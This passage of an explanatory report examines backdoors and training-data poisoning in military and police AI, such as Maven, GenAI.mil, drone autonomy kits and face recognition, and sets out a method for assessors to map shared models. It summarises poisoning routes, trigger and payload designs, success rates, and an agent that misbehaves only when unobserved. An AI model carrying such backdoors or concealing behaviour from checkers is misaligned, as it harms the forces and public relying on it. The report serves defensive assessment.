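# Backdoors and poisoned training data in military and police AI: could an outsider secretly hold a trigger over a whole force?

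## What a hidden trigger over a force would involve

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in an AI model that produces a chosen behaviour when a chosen signal appears and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The signal is called the trigger, and it can be a phrase, an object in view, a date or a situation. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Researchers have been building backdoors in laboratories since 2017, first in programs that classify images and later in the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools.

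The US Department of Defense already buys AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity and planning, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with advanced models. One possible harm the study lists is an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it hold fire on any target displaying a particular visual marker. If every weapon in an army runs the same backdoored model, an enemy who knows the marker can walk past all of them. Fleet-wide compromise means that most or all of a force's deployed units contain the same hidden rule and one party can activate it in all of them together. Here, that party is an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, with no authorised role in the force or at its suppliers, though it may recruit an insider who has one.

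### How a model gets its behaviour

Programmers spell out what ordinary software should do, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how this works. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the model produces an answer for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the model gives good answers on new examples that resemble the old ones. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell what rules it follows just by looking at them.

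Large models go through several stages, and different companies may handle different stages. In pretraining, a developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, image or sound through the model for weeks or months, which gives it broad general knowledge. Post-training shapes the model for its job. The developer may continue training on examples from one field (fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Someone then combines the model with other software to make a working system, which is then deployed. Later updates often involve more fine-tuning, because repeating pretraining would cost too much. For a small image classifier, an engineer can instead download a general-purpose network and retrain only its last layers for the new task, which can take a few hours on a single chip.

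An attacker can poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. An attacker can also tamper with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, by changing them directly or swapping in an altered copy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) adds a rarer method, which is to alter the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations through which data flow. It is the final report of a programme at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pursues research for the US intelligence agencies.

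### The rule, with numbers

A backdoored model gives output close to what an honestly trained model would give, unless the input, say a photograph, contains the trigger. It then gives the payload instead.

In a hypothetical case, a roadside camera sorts vehicles into military and civilian. The trigger is an orange square on the bonnet, and the payload is the label "civilian". A tester has 500 photographs of each sort, none with an orange square. A model without the backdoor makes 25 mistakes on each sort, so it gets 950 of the 1,000 right. The backdoored model calls 27 military vehicles civilian instead of 25, so it gets 948 right. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, is 95.0% for the model without the backdoor and 94.8% for the backdoored one, a gap too small for a tester to remark on.

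The tester adds the square to 100 photographs of military vehicles, and the backdoored model classifies 96 of them as civilian, an attack success rate of 96%, counting one photograph per vehicle. A model without the backdoor would have misclassified about five of them anyway. False firing is when the payload appears without the trigger. Here it accounts for two extra mistakes among 500 unmarked military vehicles, or 0.4%, and the tester cannot tell those two from the other 25 mistakes.

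Both rates have to be interpreted differently outside the test. A moving vehicle appears in many frames. If the attacker needs the label "civilian" in ten frames running, and each frame succeeds independently 96% of the time, the attack works only about 66% of the time. A payload that has to appear just once is much easier to achieve, since even a 20% rate per frame gives it an 89% chance over ten frames. These figures are rough guides, because successive frames of one vehicle are not really independent. The number of false firings grows with the size of the force. If its cameras together film 10,000 unmarked military vehicles a day, a 0.4% rate would add 40 mistakes a day to 500 ordinary ones, and these might go unnoticed unless someone was counting.

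### From stop signs to soldiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea to the research literature. It describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network, because training is expensive, and accepts the result if its accuracy on the customer's private test images reaches a target. A malicious trainer has to meet that target while also making the network misbehave on every input that contains the trigger. The trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the main one, because the customer has specified the architecture and would notice the extra part. The trainer must therefore find weights that make the one permitted network do both jobs.

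Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that was dark in every unaltered image, so ordinary digits could not set it off. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then tested a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs, using 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images, pasted a small picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and labeled the marked stop signs "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original and altered images together.

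With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of single images of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The rate was 93.7% with a picture of a flower and 94.2% with a picture of a bomb. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the square, 90.2% for the flower and 87.1% for the bomb, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Inside the network, they found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, so training had built something like the test P(x) into the weights.

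In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the averages don't show. A customer could have spotted it by comparing each class of sign against a network without the backdoor. The attacker also controlled the entire training run, which is far more access than an outsider normally has, and the street test used one photograph. *BadNets* showed that an ordinary network can hold a rule of this kind and still pass an accuracy test. It did not show how easily an outsider could put one there, which is the subject of much of the later research.

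That research also broadened the range of triggers and payloads. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car in the picture, and payloads that go well beyond a wrong label, such as code with deliberate security holes. In one demonstration, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) produced its payload only when signs in its surroundings suggested that no human was checking its work.

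IARPA's *TrojAI*, the public summary of the agency's programme to detect backdoors in finished models, gives a military version of the stop sign example. A classifier separates possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, and an attacker trains it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA says the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or present only when the adversary wants it. An arbitrary military patch would not meet this requirement, because soldiers commonly wear patches and the classifier would fail its first serious test. The attacker would need a particular patch that does not appear in the developer's test images and that the attacker's own troops could sew on the night before an operation.

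A backdoor of this type ties one signal to one behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish it from a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve a particular actor. A model with a secret loyalty chooses its actions to fit the situation and may need no specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for sophisticated secret loyalties, but might soon. Narrow ones already exist in the laboratory, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first models deliberately trained to have them. It treats fixed-trigger backdoors and secret loyalties as two ends of one scale, with the harmful behaviour appearing in more circumstances towards the secret-loyalty end.

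### Failures that look like a backdoor

A weapon that ignores an enemy soldier may have a backdoor, or its classifier may just be inaccurate, perhaps because its training images showed few soldiers in snow. Reese and colleagues found this a persistent problem. When a network keeps getting one category wrong, an investigator can struggle to tell whether someone planted the fault. Models also learn false shortcuts without any tampering, such as associating cows with grass. An adversary who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a trigger, without ever having touched the model.

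Someone may also have crafted an input to fool a clean model, which researchers call an adversarial example. The attacker searches for a pattern, often an odd-looking one, that makes the finished model give the wrong answer. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern beforehand and trains the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be as ordinary as a yellow sticker. However, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's classification of attacks on AI, note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Any assessment of a shared model should still cover adversarial examples, because a pattern that fools one copy of a clean model will fool the other copies too, and the attacker doesn't need access to the supply chain.

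People often call a hacked control link a "backdoor" too, but it is a different problem from a backdoor in a model's weights. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree had a hidden remote-access tunnel. Anybody with the right access key could control every dog on the tunnel network and look through its cameras. That control over a whole fleet depended on a network connection, which an engineer can look for and cut. A backdoor in the weights works on a unit with no connection, as long as the trigger gets in front of its sensors. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity, and a force should too, because the people and tools that find a rogue connection will not find a rule in the weights.

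Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A system built on one usually combines its operator's instructions with outside material, such as an email or a captured document, in a single text. An attacker can insert an instruction into the outside material, and the model may follow it. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the attacker has to deliver the instruction again for each attack. The instruction also has to state what the attacker wants, so an analyst who examines the document has a fair chance of recognising it. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be an ordinary phrase that doesn't reveal its purpose to a reader, because the link to the payload is stored in the weights.

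### One model, many copies

Someone bribing soldiers to betray their army must win them over one at a time, and each approach is another chance to be reported. An attacker who alters an AI model before it is distributed alters every copy, with no extra work for each one. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese operatives who used to break into American software one system at a time instead poison a single popular coding model, and the flaws spread through banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The scenario shows how one alteration could spread, but it isn't evidence that such an attack is likely.

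Copying also helps the defender. A unit that catches one bribed soldier learns little about the others, but a technician who finds the hidden rule in one copy has found it in all of them, and the force can withdraw the model everywhere. Because the attacker could lose a large investment in a day, they have a strong reason not to use the trigger for small gains or test it in the field more than necessary.

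To compromise a whole force, an outsider needs six conditions to be met. The units must run the same model, or models with a common ancestor. The outsider must gain access to that model's training data or weights. The triggered behavior must be useful to the outsider, such as holding fire or reporting an enemy column as civilian traffic. The backdoor must survive any further training by the supplier and the force. It must also go undetected in their tests. Finally, the trigger must reach the units when the outsider wants it to, while staying secret from the force and rare enough not to go off by accident. Because all six conditions are necessary, the chance of compromising a whole force can be no higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one.

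## Finding out which units depend on the same model

To estimate how much of a force one altered model could affect, an assessor needs a list of the models each unit relies on and where each model came from. An army's equipment list is a poor guide to this, because drones from different makers may run the same target-recognition model, and identical drones may run different versions of it.

An entry that just says "AI" is no use on this list. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. This matters for backdoors too, because a model that summarises reports and a model that spots tanks have different weights and usually different suppliers, and an attacker could gain different things from each.

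### Six layers to check

The first layer is the base model, the general-purpose model that comes out of pretraining. Only a few companies make the most capable ones, so products with different names can have the same model inside. The assessor asks each supplier for the exact version. If the force holds the file of weights, a technician can also compute its hash, a short fingerprint that matches only when two files are identical. Often the force has no file to check, because the model runs in a data centre and units send their questions to it. The assessor then counts the people and systems connected to that model.

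Fine-tuning a base model on a force's own examples produces a new file with a new hash, so 50 models tuned from the same base look unrelated. The assessor has to group them by base model, because a hidden rule in that model may have passed to all of them. Some customisation doesn't change the weights. A custom chatbot may be just a page of instructions and a few attached files, and thousands can run on one model.

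The perception model turns images, radar or sound into labels such as "tank" or "person". Units can depend on the same model without having it on their own equipment if a central office runs it and sends them the results.

Control software turns a model's output into an action, such as drawing a box on a screen or steering a drone. Much of it is ordinary code that an engineer can read. It limits the damage from a wrong output, for instance by requiring a person to confirm each target.

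Many language-model systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A shared collection could expose every system that searches it to the same trigger or injected instruction.

The last layer is the update channel, through which units receive new versions. Units with nothing else in common may still get their files from the same server.

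Suppose a brigade has 900 drones, 300 from each of three makers. Two of the makers license the same perception model, so altering that model could affect 600 drones. An assessor who looked only at the equipment list would put the maximum at 300. So far, 200 of the 600 have installed the model's latest version. If someone put a backdoor in that version, those 200 have it now and the other 400 will get it when they update. All 900 drones take their updates from one server at headquarters, so someone who controlled that server might be able to reach the whole brigade.

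### Advice and action

The assessor also has to find out what a wrong output would cause. An advisory system gives its output to a person, who must act before anyone uses force. An acting system sends its output to a motor or weapon, within limits that a person set earlier. The assessor can tell them apart by asking whether a wrong output would turn the drone or fire the weapon if nobody nearby did anything.

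People who check only what a model flags are much better at catching false alarms than missed targets. Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 satellite images as showing tanks, and an analyst opens only those 200. The analyst has a good chance of noticing if a payload made the model report a tank in an empty field, but won't see a real tank that the payload made it overlook, because that image is among the 9,800 that nobody opens. It may therefore be easier for an enemy to hide a column from an advisory system than to provoke a strike.

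### The Maven Smart System

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir, to combine intelligence and plan operations. It draws on drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The government owns the system and contractors operate it. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people used it, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On October 1 the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised staff at every level.

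*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An outsider who wanted to corrupt all that analysis would once have had to get into several systems, but can now target one main platform. Poland, a US ally, has signed a contract for Maven too, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). An assessor in Warsaw would need to ask whether the Polish version will run the same models as the American one, because buying the same platform doesn't guarantee that.

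The figure of 100,000 is the number of people with access to a platform that contains more than one model. The platform's image recognition depends on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and runs a vision programme also named Maven. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, this programme feeds its detections into several other platforms and shares models with partners for use in their own tools. A unit with no Maven account could therefore still depend on NGA's models.

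These models learn from images in which people have labelled the objects, and NGA says its algorithms rely heavily on this labelling. One contract covers much of the work. It went to the start-up Enabled Intelligence, whose partners include the defence company BAE Systems, and is worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. The assessor should record the labelling contract alongside the models, since several models may have learned from the same labels.

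Maven also uses large language models, and these changed during 2026. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks, but negotiations broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and Maven had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

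A January map of the shared models would have been badly wrong by autumn. Replacing Claude would have removed any backdoor it contained from Maven, but it also brought in new models that an assessor would have to examine from scratch. NGA's vision models are a separate layer, so replacing a language model would not remove a backdoor from them.

The US military used Maven for targeting decisions in its 2026 conflict with Iran (Probasco, 2026, *The Data Is the Target*), and Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that the AI picks the targets. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's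 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

With those numbers, people could end up spending far less time on each strike. Fifty people working eight-hour days for ten days put in 4,000 hours, or four hours for each strike. One person working for four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Other officers may review the plan afterwards, so a target may get more than 14 seconds of attention. But a planner working at that speed can't look closely at the imagery behind every recommendation, and would probably catch only the more obvious errors.

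A United Nations mission reported that a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 157 people. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry and the AI's part remains unsettled. If Bloomberg and Petraeus are both right, the person who was supposed to check the recommendation failed to stop a disastrous strike. That could have happened whether the recommendation resulted from old data, an unintended error in a model or a backdoor.

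### Chatbots for defence staff

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose language models, open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). More than 2 million people used it in one week that September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about 20 times as many as have used Maven, though GenAI.mil users' work is much further from combat. The Pentagon presents its version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

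Three companies trained the three models, so the 2 million users don't all depend on the same model. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that staff can get "a first, second and third opinion". An assessor would want to know how many do, because Gemini was the only model on the platform for almost nine months, and people who are used to one model may not consult another.

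Customised assistants make the platform look more varied than it is. By June 2026 users had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026). Yet in September an official with access complained to Vincent that users couldn't build agents there or connect the platform to an email inbox. Perhaps the office counts any customised chatbot as an agent, while the official meant software that carries out tasks by itself. The difference matters to an assessor because a backdoored chatbot can mislead its reader, but a backdoored agent could also send emails or change files.

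Units can also depend on the same documents. In June, CDAO began moving a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. The Pentagon's Gemini can also check its answers against Google Search, according to CDAO. Unlike the policy library, which has official custodians, the web is open to anyone, so when people use the search feature, an outsider's text could enter the model's input without a break-in.

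Staff normally read the output before anyone acts on it. A payload might understate how much fuel an exercise needs, or leave an awkward rule out of a policy summary. Such mistakes could do real damage if they spread through many offices, but several people would have to act on them before any weapon was involved.

### Software that steers drones

Autonomy software comes closest to acting without a human. Wood and colleagues distinguish three uses of AI in weapons. In last-mile targeting, the software takes over for the final approach, often because the drone has lost contact with its operator. A second kind of system runs a whole engagement by itself, and a third coordinates a swarm.

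In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 last-mile targeting kits by the end of that year. Each kit is a small computer that manufacturers can fit to different types of drone. A pilot picks the target on a video feed, and the software then follows it and can steer the drone over roughly the last kilometre even if jamming cuts the radio link. The 33,000 figure was a delivery target, and an assessor would still have to find out how many kits are in use and how many run the same software release.

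The pilot makes the decision before the software takes over. If a payload made the tracker lose any vehicle with a certain marking, the drone could miss after losing its link, when nobody could correct it. Making the drone attack its own side would be harder, since the pilot has usually sent it towards the enemy and it has little battery left to go anywhere else.

Larger aircraft are heading the same way. The American company Shield AI has flown its Hivemind autonomy software on several types of aircraft, including a modified F-16 fighter. NGA aims to supply vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. If it does, the models that now advise analysts, or closely related ones, could end up guiding machines. The assessor should then move those models from the advisory column to the acting one, even if their weights have not changed.

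Some weapons act alone but have no trained model to corrupt. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Its original design uses radar and rules that engineers wrote, so an attacker would have to tamper with ordinary software. The worry about backdoors in a model's weights applies to systems that both act alone and rely on a trained model.

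### Police systems

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and they mostly buy their own software. A police chief can list the software their own department uses but can't see how many other departments depend on the same model. The supplier can see this, so an assessor of police systems should start with the suppliers' customer lists.

Many separate forces can depend on one face recognition model. Clearview AI trained a matching model and runs it over billions of photographs copied from the internet. An officer uploads a picture and gets back possible matches. Clearview has also offered its service to Ukraine, as Wood and colleagues describe, so American police and a foreign army at war could rely on the same supplier. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have both used software from the Japanese company NEC to scan faces in public places and alert officers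 nearby.

An officer decides whether to stop or arrest someone, but this check can fail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched a shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. That match was an ordinary error, but an attacker could use a payload to produce a false match deliberately, or to prevent the software from ever matching a particular agent's face. A suppressed match would be much harder to notice, because officers would have no alert to investigate.

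Report-writing assistants are further from the use of force. In April 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The officer must review and sign each draft. Axon said at launch that Draft One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so departments that bought it shared a base model with one another and with OpenAI's other customers. The officer may spot an invented detail, having been at the scene, but a prosecutor who reads the report later wasn't there. An altered sentence about who moved first could affect a trial.

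Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many other departments have since done the same. These drones normally carry cameras and no weapons. A remote pilot watches the video and tells the officers on the way what to expect. If the drone uses a trained model to avoid obstacles, a backdoor in that model could make the drone stop or crash. The officers would then arrive without that information and might make worse decisions about using force.

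### Filling in the map

Most of the widely shared models in these forces give advice, identify people or objects, or draft text. An outsider who triggered a backdoor in one of them would usually corrupt people's decisions rather than take control of their weapons. The attack would work only if those people trusted the false output or overlooked what was missing from it. The main exception is drone guidance, where the easiest attack to imagine is one that makes a weapon miss.

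The table below applies the map to the Maven Smart System as it stood in autumn 2026. The last row records what happens after the output.

| Layer | What Maven's users share | What the assessor still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Language models including ChatGPT and Grok | How many users and applications rely on each version? |
| Task-specific tuning | Any models tuned on classified data, which the Pentagon can't train in commercial data centres | Which tuned models have the same ancestor? |
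| Perception model | NGA's vision models, which also serve other platforms | Do all commands get detections from the same version? |
| Control software | One Palantir platform with more than 100,000 users | Which steps can run without a person's approval? |
| Retrieved documents | Intelligence, troop records and supply data | Which data feeds reach every command? |
| Update channel | Central teams that send out new algorithms | Can one release reach every network on the same day? |
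| After the output | People who plan and approve strikes | How long do they have, and do they see the original images? |

A supplier may refuse to answer some of these questions, or may not know the answers. Until there is an answer, the assessor should assume that the units share the layer. This may lead to an unnecessary check, but wrongly assuming that the units don't share the layer could mean that nobody looks for a hidden rule present in every unit.

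## Tracing who could alter the data or the weights

Once an assessor knows which units share a model, the next step is to list everyone who could have changed it before it reached them. For example, a university may have first trained a drone's vision model on pictures from the web. A contractor may then have labelled the images used to train it to spot tanks, and a server at headquarters may have sent it to the drone. The table lists six places where an outsider could get in, starting with the one that needs the least access.

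| Way in | What the outsider must reach | What they need not know | Force models it could touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text and images | A web page that a developer will copy | Who will train on it, or how | Chatbots, and vision models that start from public pictures |
| Bought data and labels | A data supplier or labelling team | The model's weights | Vision models, and any model tuned on outside data |
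| Records of other agents' work | A website or tool that the recorded agent uses | What else is in the training data | Agents that use software tools |
| Downloaded models and add-ons | An account on a public model library | Who will download the model, or what they will train it on | Systems built on public models, including small ones that run in the field |
| Model architecture | The code that defines the model's layers | The training data and the final weights | Systems whose engineers run model code they haven't read |
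| Stored weights and updates | Write access to a file store or release server | The training data | Every unit that gets its files from there |

The easier routes give the outsider less control. An outsider can poison a web page from home but can't choose which models will be trained on it. With write access to a force's update server, they could choose the force, the version and the day, but they would first have to get into a guarded network.

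### Public text and images

Developers of large models copy billions of pages and pictures from the web, far more than their staff could look at. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten popular datasets and found two ways an outsider could be certain of getting chosen material into such a collection.

One attack exploits image datasets that are just lists of web addresses with captions. Many datasets are published this way because cost, privacy and copyright make it hard to publish the pictures themselves. Developers download the pictures later, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired name can choose the pictures that developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million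 images.

The other way is to exploit datasets made from periodic copies of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. If a vandal changes an article just before the copying program reaches it, the copy keeps the change even if a moderator removes it from the live site minutes later.

The $60 would only have bought the ability to put pictures in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues didn't use those pictures to build a backdoored model, and in 2023 they knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset. They added a check to the most popular download program that compares each picture with a hash recorded when the publisher made the list. The check rejects swapped pictures, but also pictures that their owners have harmlessly resized. For editable sites, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or waiting for trusted moderators to undo bad edits before releasing the copy.

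The attacks of 2023 are therefore easier to block now, if developers use the fixes. But a hash check can't help if a page was already malicious when the publisher listed it. Researchers have also moved from getting material into a dataset to testing what it could do there. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in poisoning pretraining data to put backdoors into AI agents. One of the attacks aims to run the attacker's code on the victim's computer.

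Someone who plants poisoned text on the web doesn't need to know who will train on it, but they have little control over which models do. Text meant for the Pentagon's chatbot could also end up in the training data for chatbots in the attacker's own country. The more people use those chatbots, the more likely someone is to set off the payload by accident and report it. The attacker also can't see whether a developer's filter has removed the text. They can test the public version of a chatbot when it comes out, but not the version on a classified network, which may be different.

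### Bought data and labels

An outsider who infiltrates a data supplier, or poses as one, can put poisoned examples directly into the data a developer buys. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this route and two others on AI agents, using two sets of practice tasks. In τ-Bench the agent handles customers' orders for a shop or an airline, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The payload in every test was to send the user's private information to the attacker's server.

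For the shop, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 4,000 clean records of an agent at work mixed with some poisoned ones. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned records, but it worked in about 1% of tasks with 80 and 97% with 100, counting one attempt at each task. On WebArena, 454 poisoned records among about 45,000 gave a success rate of 99%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. Other research on language models also found that a small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor.

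The backdoored agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a buyer who measured only performance would not have noticed the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues also ran the data through four AI models that look for harmful content, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned records. The one with the highest score also flagged more than half of the harmless shop records, because it reacted to any address or credit card number. Larger models were no safer, and with 200 poisoned records, the attack worked in 47% of tasks on a model with 3 billion weights and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

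These were shop assistants, not a soldier's targeting software, but a supplier could be in the same position with either. A supplier who can provide a few hundred finished training examples doesn't need to see the model, or know much about how the buyer will train it, to plant a backdoor.

A contractor who labels aerial images for NGA, the US agency that supplies Maven's vision models, may be able to change only the labels, whereas Gu and colleagues changed both the pictures and the labels to build their stop-sign backdoor. The contractor's trigger would then have to be something already in the pictures, such as an unusual type of lorry.

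One dishonest labeller can't do much with that. Suppose a contractor has 100 people labelling 200,000 images, and the unusual lorry appears in 1,000 of them. If the contractor hands out images at random, each person sees about ten of the lorries. If three people label every image and the majority decides, a lone labeller can't change any of the results. But someone who can edit the finished file of labels can change all 1,000. An assessor visiting the contractor should spend less time on the people drawing boxes around vehicles and more on whoever merges their work.

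### Records of other agents' work

Developers increasingly train agents on records of other agents' actions. They record a strong model, the teacher, as it uses websites and tools, then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on the records. This saves paying people to demonstrate each task. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an outsider can poison these records without access to the dataset.

The outsider hides an instruction in a website or tool that they control and the teacher model uses. This is ordinary prompt injection, and if the teacher obeys, the damage would normally end with that session. But here the developer records the session and trains the student model on it, so the student learns to do the same. The outsider needs some influence over the websites or tools the teacher uses and a fair idea of how the teacher will behave, but doesn't need to see the training data or the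 student.

In the shop test, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, and 200 of the 4,000 training records were poisoned. On WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 were poisoned, even though other AI models had checked the records and removed the poor ones. When Boisvert and colleagues showed the fine-tuned student models the same hidden instruction, they followed it in 100% of the shop tasks and 92% of the web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning.

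Those starting figures show that the models were already vulnerable to the instruction, and the training made that weakness much worse. The trigger was the instruction itself, so an analyst who found it on a page could read what the attacker wanted. A trigger that looks like an innocent phrase would be more useful to a foreign service, but this experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant one this way.

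Screening did better here on one test, where one of the four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms. That would still have left almost 400 poisoned records, and 225 had been enough in the direct poisoning test for the backdoor to work at least occasionally.

An army that trains its agents on records collected from its own agents on a closed network avoids most of the risk from poisoned web pages, because outsiders can't put pages there. The risk is greater when an army buys a ready-made agent, because the maker may have trained it on records from the open web.

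### Downloaded models and add-ons

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and other people upload tuned versions to public libraries such as Hugging Face. Many also share adapters, which are small files of adjustments to a base model. An outsider can upload a backdoored model and describe it as a better version of a popular one. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that backdoored adapters also spread when other users merge them into new models and upload the results, so a supplier may download a backdoored model whose uploader believes it is clean.

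Scanning the file doesn't solve this. The libraries' scanners look for hidden code that runs when someone opens a file, which has been a problem there. A backdoor in the weights is only more numbers, so this kind of scanner can't detect it.

Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens when a careful developer downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples, and in every WebArena task. To plant it, they had poisoned between a quarter and half of the training data, which is a large share but realistic for someone who publishes their own model and controls what goes into it. One defence they tried looks at how fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks, so it was unusable.

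Microsoft took up the same danger in November 2026, when *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment published the same month. The team built backdoored coding agents from two small open-weight models. Coding agents read a programmer's files, write code and run commands, often with little supervision. The trigger was a word in a file's name or contents, so the agent encountered it during ordinary work. The payload deleted the programmer's work, leaked every command typed on the machine or opened a way in for the attacker.

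Syros and colleagues tested the models on five software projects that the models hadn't seen in training, with one attempt per trial. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the payload ran and did its damage in 84% to 95% of trials. With half as much poison, the rate fell to between 33% and 63%. The payload almost never ran without the trigger. The poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers briefly trained them further on clean tasks. The smaller model then beat the original on one of two coding tests, 35.6% to 31.0%, and came close to it on the other, while the attack success rate reached 96.2%. The larger model recovered less and still scored below its original overall.

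A supplier who chose between the two small models on the first of those tests would pick the one with the backdoor. The attack also doesn't need a large laboratory, since the first stage ran on one data-centre chip and the second on four. But Syros and colleagues controlled all of the training, so their results are evidence about publishing a backdoored model, not about whether an outsider could get that much poison into somebody else's dataset.

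An attacker who publishes a model can make its backdoor work only in a particular program, even without controlling who downloads the model. In one version, Syros and colleagues made the payload depend on both the trigger word and the program running the model. The larger model then produced the payload in 95% of trials inside the chosen program and in none inside a different one. A foreign service might use this to target only the users of one program, which would also leave fewer people to discover the backdoor by accident.

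This route matters most for equipment that must work offline. A drone or a vehicle can't carry the largest models, and a supplier in a hurry may start from a small one that someone else has already tuned. The assessor should ask for the whole chain of downloads, because a supplier who says "we used a well-known open model" may have used a stranger's improved version rather than the developer's original file.

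### The model's architecture

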